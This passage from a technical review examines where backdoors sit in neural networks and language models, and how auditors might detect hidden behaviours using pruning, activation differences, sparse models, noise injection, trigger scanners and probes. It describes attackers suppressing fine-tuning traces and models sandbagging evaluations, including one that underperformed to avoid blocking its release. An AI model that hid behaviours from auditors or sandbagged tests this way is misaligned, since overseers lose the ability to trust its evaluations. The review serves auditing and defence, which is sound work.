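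Conversely, pruning can fail even if the backdoor has its own neurons. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes a clean-label attack on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. The paper tested pruning by removing the least active neurons in one layer until clean accuracy fell by four points. The ASR stayed the same in three of the tested combinations of data and network and fell by at most 28 points in the others, with large differences between runs.

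The paper attributes this to the trigger using neurons that the network also uses for clean inputs. That is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it, because Fine-Pruning also failed against Qi and colleagues' inserted detector, which had its own channels.

### Unused directions

The second version of the two-neuron network has no weight that serves only the trigger. Clean data still do not constrain what the network does when $u$ and $a$ differ, because the two are always equal on clean inputs.

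*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) develops a theory of this kind of freedom. One of its theorems concerns linear models whose inputs have many more dimensions than the clean data occupy. If the data occupy $s$ dimensions and the classes are a margin $\gamma$ apart, the theorem requires at least on the order of

$$\frac{s \log(s/\delta)}{\gamma^2}$$

input dimensions, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. A random patch then lies mostly outside the dimensions that the data occupy, and training on enough clean and poisoned examples produces a working backdoor with high clean accuracy. Excess capacity in this sense is a property of the type of model and the data. It does not point to particular weights, because a single unused direction can involve all of them.

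Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a model in which one can follow both cases. A single neuron classifies points from two overlapping clouds:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u \cdot x)^2 + c.$$

Here $u$ is a direction the neuron responds to, and $w$, $\beta$ and $c$ are trained. The attacker adds a trigger $\alpha v$, with strength $\alpha$ and direction $v$, to a fraction $\pi$ of the points in one class and gives them the other label. The main results assume that the trigger is hidden, meaning that a cleanly trained classifier does not respond to it.

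If $\beta$ is fixed at zero, poisoning tilts $w$ against the trigger. If $v$ has a nonzero entry for every input, this changes every weight, including those that the clean task uses, yet clean accuracy barely changes. If $\beta$ is trained too, poisoning makes it negative, and the squared term detects the trigger. Clean training leaves $\beta$ at exactly zero, so in this case the backdoor uses a spare parameter.

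The backdoor does not need that parameter. For small $\pi$, both versions approach the same maximum ASR as the trigger gets stronger. The trigger strength they require is proportional to $\pi^{-1/2}$ without the squared term and $\pi^{-1/4}$ with it. An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many points therefore needs a trigger 10 times as strong in the first case and about 3.2 times as strong in the second. For two MNIST digits, with $\pi = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 1$, the ASR is 15% without the squared term and 97% with it.

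Seddik and Seddik attribute the advantage to feature learning, but for the exact results they set $u$ to the best direction for detecting the trigger instead of training it. When they trained all the parameters together, $u$ reached 60% to 95% of the maximum overlap with the trigger.

### A trigger as a simple rule

A simpler explanation for small backdoor subnetworks is that recognising one fixed patch takes little computation, so it needs few weights whether or not the network has any to spare. The subnetwork's size would then reflect how simple the trigger is, not where training put the backdoor in the network.

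Networks learn backdoors quickly, which supports this explanation. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) reports that, for nine attacks, the average training error fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones in the first few epochs. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a two-layer branch alongside a deeper image classifier and averaged their outputs. Early in training, the small branch had a higher ASR and a lower clean accuracy than the deeper classifier under five attacks.

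Two layers are therefore enough to learn these triggers quickly. But Zhu and colleagues added the small branch themselves, so the experiment does not show that a network without one would learn the trigger in only a few weights.

They also compared how two ResNet-18 networks represented poisoned images. The poisoned images formed a fairly isolated group in the network pretrained on ImageNet but were mixed with the clean images in the one trained from scratch. Backdoors that attackers add by fine-tuning, as in most of the language-model experiments, may therefore be easier to separate than those in classifiers trained from scratch. However, the comparison relies on two-dimensional plots of the representations, and the same weights can produce representations that are far apart.

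If the subnetwork is small because the trigger and behaviour are simple, more complicated ones should need more weights in the same type of network. The detectors that Qi and colleagues inserted are consistent with this, since one channel was enough for a patch but three were not enough for a colour filter. In language models, Hughes and colleagues found that sentiment steering, which changes the tone of whole answers, was spread at least as widely through the network as general ability, though damage to the models makes that result uncertain.

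A direct test would apply the same pruning to a clean rule that is as simple and as frequent as the backdoor. One could add an eleventh class to CIFAR-10, made up of 500 photographs with a second patch, all correctly labelled "patch". If a subnetwork of about 139 weights could recognise this class but not the other ten, small subnetworks would not be specific to backdoors. The test would also need a version with the patch on a blank background, because a trigger on a photograph has to override the features of another class.

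Chen and colleagues did not include such a rule. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, where they pruned language models for simple tasks that nobody had planted. They trained small models on Python code while keeping most weights at zero (about 999 out of 1,000 in the sparsest models). For each of 20 tasks, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that did the task well, replacing each removed unit's output with its average.

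In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the circuit for this needs only 12 units and nine weights. Across the tasks, removing a circuit's units from the full model severely impaired performance, so the model does use the parts that the masks found. Small circuits like these are therefore not unique to backdoors.

The quotation-mark circuit also resembles the two-neuron example. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 presumably serve other purposes, so counting weights makes the circuit look more separate than counting neurons would.

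The size of a circuit depends on the network as well as on the simplicity of the task. For the same tasks, Gao and colleagues found circuits about 16 times as large in ordinary dense models as in sparse models that predicted code equally well. A fair comparison between the circuits for a trigger and a clean rule would therefore have to use the same network.

### Where networks store memorised examples

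Like a poisoned image, a mislabelled training image has a label that contradicts its content, but it shares no trigger with other images, so the network has to memorise it individually. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) examined whether networks memorise such images in specific parts of the model. They mislabelled 10% of the training images and trained image classifiers until the classifiers fitted nearly all the training images.

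They first looked for layers responsible for memorisation. They reset one layer of a trained ResNet-9 to its starting weights, froze the others and retrained the layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, even though these images were not used in the retraining. The other layers must already have contained the necessary information.

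They also compared the gradients, the changes to the weights that would most reduce the error, for the two groups of images. If the groups relied on entirely different weights, their gradients would be unrelated, with a cosine similarity of zero. While the network was memorising the wrong labels, the similarity was mostly below −0.75 in every layer, so the two groups pushed many of the same weights in opposite directions. Some negative similarity is expected near the end of any training run, when the gradients of all examples cancel out, but the two groups' gradients can cancel each other only in weights that both groups affect.

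For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled images, Maini and colleagues then removed the most important channels from the CIFAR-10 ResNet-9 one at a time until the prediction changed. This took an average of 5.1 channels for mislabelled images and 15.7 for the others. The removed channels lay in similar layers for both groups. Accuracy on the other training images was about 10 points higher after removing the channels for a mislabelled image than after removing those for a correctly labelled one.

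Maini and colleagues conclude that memorisation is confined to a small number of neurons, but their experiment more directly measures how easily a prediction can be changed. The network may use many channels to recognise a typical frog, so that no small group of them determines the result. For a memorised example, it may score the wrong label only slightly above the others. Removing five channels could then change the prediction even if many others helped to store the example, just as removing a few neurons can disable a much larger backdoor.

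They also changed the training so that memorisation went to channels they had chosen. Their method, example-tied dropout, keeps some channels active for all images and activates others only for particular images. After training, they switched off the image-specific channels.

| Dataset | Fit to wrong labels, before → after | Accuracy on correctly labelled training images, before → after | Test accuracy, before → after |
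|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| House numbers | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

So memorised examples can occupy removable channels if the training method puts them there, much as Wang and colleagues' reconstruction task led the network to store backdoors in a replaceable head. Most of the correctly labelled images that the network stopped classifying correctly were ambiguous or unusual, and it presumably had to memorise those too.

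In one series, increasing the share of channels active for all images from 10% to 60% raised the remaining fit to wrong labels from 2.8% to 6.9%. More memorisation seems to occur in the shared channels when there are more of them. Yet a network with only 40% of its parameters, trained without the special method, still memorised 99.8% of the wrong labels.

### Training with less capacity

If a backdoor needs spare parameters, removing them before poisoning should prevent it. Liu and colleagues' pruning-aware attack tests this, although they designed it to evade a defence. The attacker trains a clean network, removes the dormant neurons from its last convolutional layer and then trains it on poisoned data. If the network fails to learn both the original task and the backdoor, the attacker restores one neuron at a time until it learns both.

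The resulting ASR was almost the same as with the ordinary attack for faces (99.8% against 100%) and speech (78% against 77%). For traffic signs it was lower (89.9% against 99.1%), and clean accuracy also fell. Dormant neurons are therefore not essential to the attack, at least in this layer. The remaining neurons and the other layers may still have had spare capacity.

Other experiments vary the size of the whole model, and most find that larger models are easier to backdoor. *SoK* (2023), an evaluation of triggers in image classification, found this by comparing different network designs. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) found the same for models trained to give matching inputs similar representations. The attack never succeeded with 1 million parameters, sometimes succeeded with 5 million and consistently succeeded with 30 million. However, a model with 1 million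 parameters may also have learned the ordinary task poorly, in which case its failure would be weak evidence about spare capacity.

*Attack of the Tails* (2020) varies the width of a text model in federated learning between 25 and 200. The backdoor was easy to insert at widths of 100 or more and harder below that, but performance on the main task also fell at the smaller widths. The attack uses rare natural inputs instead of an artificial trigger, so its backdoor is probably harder to learn than one triggered by a patch.

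Cinà and colleagues compared two pretrained networks that they fine-tuned on photographs in ten classes. ResNet-50 is larger than ResNet-18, but also deeper.

| Poisoned share and epochs | ASR, ResNet-18 | ASR, ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy, ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10 epochs | 41.6% | 72.0% | 95.9% | 97.8% |
| 5%, 50 epochs | 52.6% | 80.7% | 97.4% | 98.8% |
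| 15%, 10 epochs | 88.0% | 94.4% | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| 15%, 50 epochs | 88.9% | 95.1% | 97.2% | 98.9% |

The larger network learned the backdoor better in every case. The smaller network's ASR was 41.6% with fewer poisoned images and 88.0% with more, at almost the same clean accuracy, so it had enough capacity for the backdoor but needed more examples to learn it. Larger networks may therefore be more vulnerable because they learn a trigger from fewer examples, rather than because they have more unused weights.

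Cinà and colleagues also found that simpler classifiers learn backdoors more slowly when regularisation, a penalty on large weights, is strong. Some strongly regularised classifiers with smooth decision boundaries had high clean accuracy, but the trigger had little effect on them. The penalty does not change the number of weights in a linear classifier, so weights that the clean task leaves unused are not enough for a backdoor if the penalty keeps them small.

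A more decisive experiment would train one network design at many widths, including some too narrow for the clean task, with the same poisoned data and enough training at each width. If backdoors need spare capacity, the ASR should fall once clean accuracy starts to drop. If a trigger is a simple rule, even very narrow networks should learn it, because a few weights that detect the patch are enough to fit hundreds of training images.

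Chen and colleagues' SNIP tickets, presumably pruned before training, come close to the narrow end of this experiment. They have far too few weights for the clean task, yet their ASR was high. If they rarely predicted the target class on inputs without the trigger, they would be strong evidence that a backdoor can form without spare parameters.

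## What these results imply for finding hidden behaviours in large models

In almost all the pruning experiments on language models, the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves. An auditor inspecting a model before its release does not know whether it has any hidden behaviour. Hughes and colleagues give the examples of an AI company employee checking whether a model undermines the company's control measures, and an outside auditor checking whether it is secretly loyal to a particular person. They assume that such an auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a version of the model known to be clean.

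### What an auditor may lack

| What the experiments had | How the researchers used it | What an auditor may have instead |
|---|---|---|
| A known behaviour | SafeSeek trains its masks to produce or prevent a particular output | A list of suspicions, or none |
| A fixed trigger | Head ablations compare prompts with and without it | A trigger that could be any phrase, topic or situation |
| Poisoned data | Chen and colleagues retrain on them after every round of pruning | Only the finished weights |
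| A clean reference model | Wu and Wang compared how clean and backdoored networks react to weight changes | An earlier version that may have the same problem |
| A backdoor added by brief fine-tuning | SafeSeek's models learned theirs from 1,000 examples | A behaviour from any stage of training |

Pruning is most difficult when the hidden behaviour is unknown, because a mask search needs an objective to optimise. Adversarial Neuron Pruning works without the trigger, but it was designed for image classifiers, where the attacker's output must be one of a few classes. A language model has many more possible outputs. An auditor who suspects a behaviour but does not know its trigger can still prune by a general rule, although this did not reliably disable the sentiment backdoors in ToxScreen.

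### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Some methods can find out what a model was trained on without knowing in advance what to look for. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary texts through models before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens $j$, they calculated the average difference in the activations $h_j$ of the middle layer:

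$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_x \big(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x)\big).$$

They then found the words this difference most resembles, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. One model had learned false facts about baking. With the difference added, it wrote about baking a cake when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

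Minder and colleagues gave these results to the language model GPT-5 and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning was for. With up to five queries to the models, it identified the general aim for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Without the results, it did so for 39%, even with 50 queries.

The method needs an earlier version of the model, but not necessarily the one immediately before the fine-tuning. In a test with five sets of false facts, comparing the tuned model with a version from before its chat training worked about as well. This would help someone auditing an open model if its developer has also published that earlier version.

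However, none of the 33 models had a backdoor. They had learned false facts, bad advice, a preference for cats or a guessing game, and Minder and colleagues think the trace arises because all the training examples share a theme. A model can then reduce its error by favouring that theme even on unrelated text. Broad training on chat data left little or no trace. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the trace considerably, and with one unrelated text per example, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify even the topic. In a typical backdoor experiment, clean examples outnumber poisoned ones by nine to one, so the trace of the backdoor may be much fainter.

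The trace also does not show which weights hold the behaviour, because $\bar\delta_j$ is a direction in the activations of a whole layer. But this direction does contribute to the behaviour. When Minder and colleagues replaced the activations along it with those of the earlier model, the error on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested.

An attacker may be able to suppress such traces. Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned some backdoored models with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on clean examples or the activations in the first half of its layers. Sentiment backdoors still worked, with an average ASR of about 68% with the trigger and 3% without it, excluding an 8-billion-weight model that the training ruined. Refusal suppression mostly failed, with an ASR of about 9%, compared with 39% without the penalty. Nobody appears to have tried Minder and colleagues' method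 on these models, but the penalty acts on the same kind of difference that the method measures.

### Models trained with sparse weights

Developers could also make models easier to inspect by training them so that most of their weights are zero. Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits in such models than in dense ones, and used one circuit to predict a mistake. The model uses this circuit to decide whether a list in Python code needs one closing bracket or two, by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute this average, and the full model did fail on long lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

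Reading the weights led to a failure nobody had been looking for, which is close to what an auditor wants. But Gao and colleagues had first chosen the task and collected examples of it to find the circuit. Of the three circuits they studied by hand, they were optimistic about tracing only the quotation-mark circuit without such examples. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and some parts they left out of their description have another 1,217.

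*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of whole circuits. Many nonzero weights in the sparse models had a recognisable function, which was not true of the dense models used for comparison. An auditor could in principle check a sparse model weight by weight, although one weight can contribute to many circuits.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of the same ability, and they don't expect to train leading models this way. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with extra layers that translate between the activations of the two. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark then changed which mark the dense model was more likely to produce. A second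 experiment of this kind had a weaker effect.

A sparse companion probably would not expose a backdoor if the trigger never occurs in the companion's training text. The companion learns to imitate the dense model on that text, so training would not reward it for copying the dense model's response to the trigger.

### Behaviours without a fixed trigger or a single location

Some of the backdoors in ToxScreen have no trigger phrase. One makes the model write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he is the subject, however the prompt refers to him. In each of the six models, the strongest version had an attack success rate (ASR) of 55% to 100% on prompts about Musk and at most 3% on other subjects. Another backdoor was trained on several phrases for Joe Biden, but in Llama-3.1-8B "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered it, with an ASR of up to 97%.

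The model had apparently linked the behaviour to prominent American politicians in general. The components that recognise such people presumably also help with ordinary questions about them, so removing these components would damage clean behaviour. But a broad trigger is easier to find by chance. An auditor who tried a list of well-known names would have discovered this backdoor without guessing the original phrases.

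Less is known about behaviours that develop over long training. Gaperon's developers planted language triggers during pretraining, and these triggers partly reuse the heads that normally determine the output language. A behaviour that nobody planted might be at least as entangled with ordinary abilities, but the pruning experiments have not tested an unplanted behaviour for which researchers know the right answer.

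Duplicated components can also hide a behaviour from an auditor who removes one head at a time and looks for a change. In one backdoored Llama-2 model, even removing several influential heads at once had no effect. Testing every combination is infeasible, because the model's 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs and more than nine trillion groups of five.

### Adding noise to the weights

An auditor can also add random noise to all the weights at once, which may reveal a hidden behaviour but cannot locate it. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) tried this on models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately do badly in tests. A developer might want a model to sandbag to avoid regulation, for example. Noise normally lowers a model's score, but the score should rise if the noise happens to damage whatever suppresses its performance.

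They added noise of about 100 different strengths, repeated this with five sets of random numbers, and calculated the improvement ratio

$$\phi = \frac{m}{b},$$

where $b$ is the score without noise and $m$ the best score with it. The table gives some of their results.

| Model and test | Reason for underperforming | Ratio when underperforming | Ratio otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Told to answer wrongly | 10.29 | 1.03 |
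| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Told to answer wrongly | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| DeepSeek-7B, school mathematics | Locked with a password | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge | Locked with a password | 3.12 | 1.01 |
| Mistral Large, school mathematics | Read that a high score would prevent its release | 1.52 | 1.08 |

Password-locked models are the most relevant here because they resemble backdoored models whose hidden behaviour is good performance. They are trained to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. Mistral Large is notable because nobody told it to do badly, but its test had only 30 problems. The best of about 500 noisy versions will often beat the original by luck, which may explain why most of the ratios in the last column are above 1.

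Later tests were less encouraging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one team trained five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify which ones. After the game, Taylor and colleagues tested noise on two password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models held back and 1.038 where they did not. On two tests, noise raised one model's score by 25%, but it also helped when the prompt contained the password. The researchers conclude that the method is unreliable and cannot distinguish deliberate from unintentional underperformance.

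The difference may come from how the models learned to underperform. One of the two had learned to imitate the output probabilities of a weaker model, which could be harder to disrupt than an instruction in the prompt. Size is a less likely explanation, since the method worked on Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion weights.

Noise is even less promising for finding ordinary backdoors. A sandbagging model holds back during the test itself, so damaging the responsible mechanism changes its score. Damaging an inactive backdoor has no effect the auditor can see, so the noise would have to activate it instead. Wu and Wang's weight changes did activate backdoors in image classifiers, but those changes were not random.

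Taylor and colleagues had more success with training. Training on a single correct example from a test restored full performance on that test in every sandbagging model. This training sometimes improved honest models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Even with this method, the auditing team classified only two of the five models correctly. One model held back only on hacking tasks, and training it on other tasks did not help, so an auditor would have had to train it on hacking tasks.

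Backdoors may likewise be easier to remove than to find. In the conference version of *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin et al. (2026) first plant known backdoors that merge with the unknown one, then train the model to respond normally to the known triggers. This lowered the average attack success rate to 4.41% and changed ordinary performance by at most 0.5%. An auditor who did this would have a safer model, but would still not know whether it had contained a backdoor before the known ones were planted.

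### Searching the weights or searching for the trigger

The broadest comparison of detection methods comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running any inputs. It is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has other models for comparison. In large models, the signs of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion takes much more computation but was arguably the most successful, especially as the test models grew.

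These detectors classify whole models rather than prune them, but magnitude pruning also relies on the weights alone. The finding is therefore a reason to doubt that magnitude pruning will identify a backdoor in a very large model without other information.

Reese and colleagues are pessimistic about applying either approach to large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ possible five-token phrases. Hughes and colleagues' lookup, which tried about 24,000 single tokens, could cover only a negligible fraction of these.

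Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, reduce the search by getting the model to reproduce its own poisoned training data. Their scanner assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour, and works as follows:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue the text, using 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
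2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in the results and joins overlapping ones.
3. It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of ordinary prompts, and measures whether the model reacts as it would to a trigger.

The third step uses three signs of a trigger: the output changes, it becomes more predictable, and the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger. For the last of these, let $\bar A_{ij}$ be the average attention from token $i$ to token $j$. If the candidate takes up the first $X$ of $N$ tokens, the scanner calculates

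$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\beta}{(N-X)\,X} \sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\; \sum_{j=1}^{X} \bar A_{ij},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant weight. A low value counts as evidence of a trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the model processes the trigger on a somewhat separate path. The pattern was clear for a backdoor that always gives the same reply, and weaker for one that makes the model write insecure code, where the output still has to fit the prompt. This fits the idea that simple backdoors are easier to separate, but attention patterns do not show whether the two paths use different weights.

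In 12 small models with the fixed-reply backdoor, the texts that most closely matched training examples came mainly from the poisoned part of the data. The scanner does not need to recover the exact trigger, because parts of it often activate the backdoor too. In one very small model, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time.

AI News reports that the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found a working trigger for the insecure-code backdoor in most but not all of six models.

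The scanner depends on memorised training examples and on a phrase that recurs in them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, not to a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to it, and that text would not have activated the backdoor. The experimenters used only one setting and short texts, so this did not test the full scanner. But at that rate, 510 attempts would yield about one relevant text, which is too few to reveal a recurring phrase. If an attacker inserted a backdoor directly into the weights, as Qi and colleagues did, the model would have no poisoned examples to memorise.

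A search may also find a trigger that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues report that models often develop such "natural" Trojans by learning shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these too, so they are worth finding.

Another possibility is to monitor the model's activations while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which linear probes, which are simple classifiers, detected almost perfectly when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. The probes did not need examples of the trigger, but they can only detect the backdoor once someone uses it. Probes were less reliable in Taylor and colleagues' game, where the other team had trained harmless habits into the models, such as overusing double negatives, and these habits caused false alarms.

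### When pruning finds nothing

How much a negative result should reassure an auditor depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the model has a hidden behaviour, $d$ the chance that the search finds such a behaviour if it exists, and $f$ the chance of a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a hidden behaviour is

$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

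Suppose that the prior probability of a hidden behaviour, $p$, is 10% and the false alarm rate, $f$, is 5%. If the search finds 80% of hidden behaviours, a negative result lowers the probability to about 2%. If it finds 20%, the probability is still almost 9%. If it finds only 5%, the same as the false alarm rate, the probability stays at 10%.

Nobody knows $d$ for pruning large models. It is probably close to zero if the auditor prunes by a general rule and then tests the model only on ordinary prompts, because those prompts wouldn't activate a backdoor before or after pruning. A mask search for a suspected behaviour is more informative if the auditor has inputs that bring the behaviour out. If the search failed, that would suggest that no small set of the units it covered controls the behaviour on those inputs, though the behaviour could still be spread over many units.

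An auditor can estimate the detection rate $d$ by planting similar behaviours in copies of the model and asking colleagues who don't know the triggers to search for them. If the colleagues find all 20 of 20 planted behaviours, the auditor can be 95% confident that $d$ is at least 86% for behaviours of that kind. But behaviours are usually planted by brief fine-tuning, so the estimate may not apply to those learned in pretraining. Hidden behaviours without a trigger phrase need separate test cases.

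Combining methods helps only if they fail in different cases. Two searches that each miss 20% of backdoors would together miss 4% if their failures were independent. But Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner looks for a short phrase, as does a token lookup, so both could easily miss a backdoor that responds to a topic or situation.
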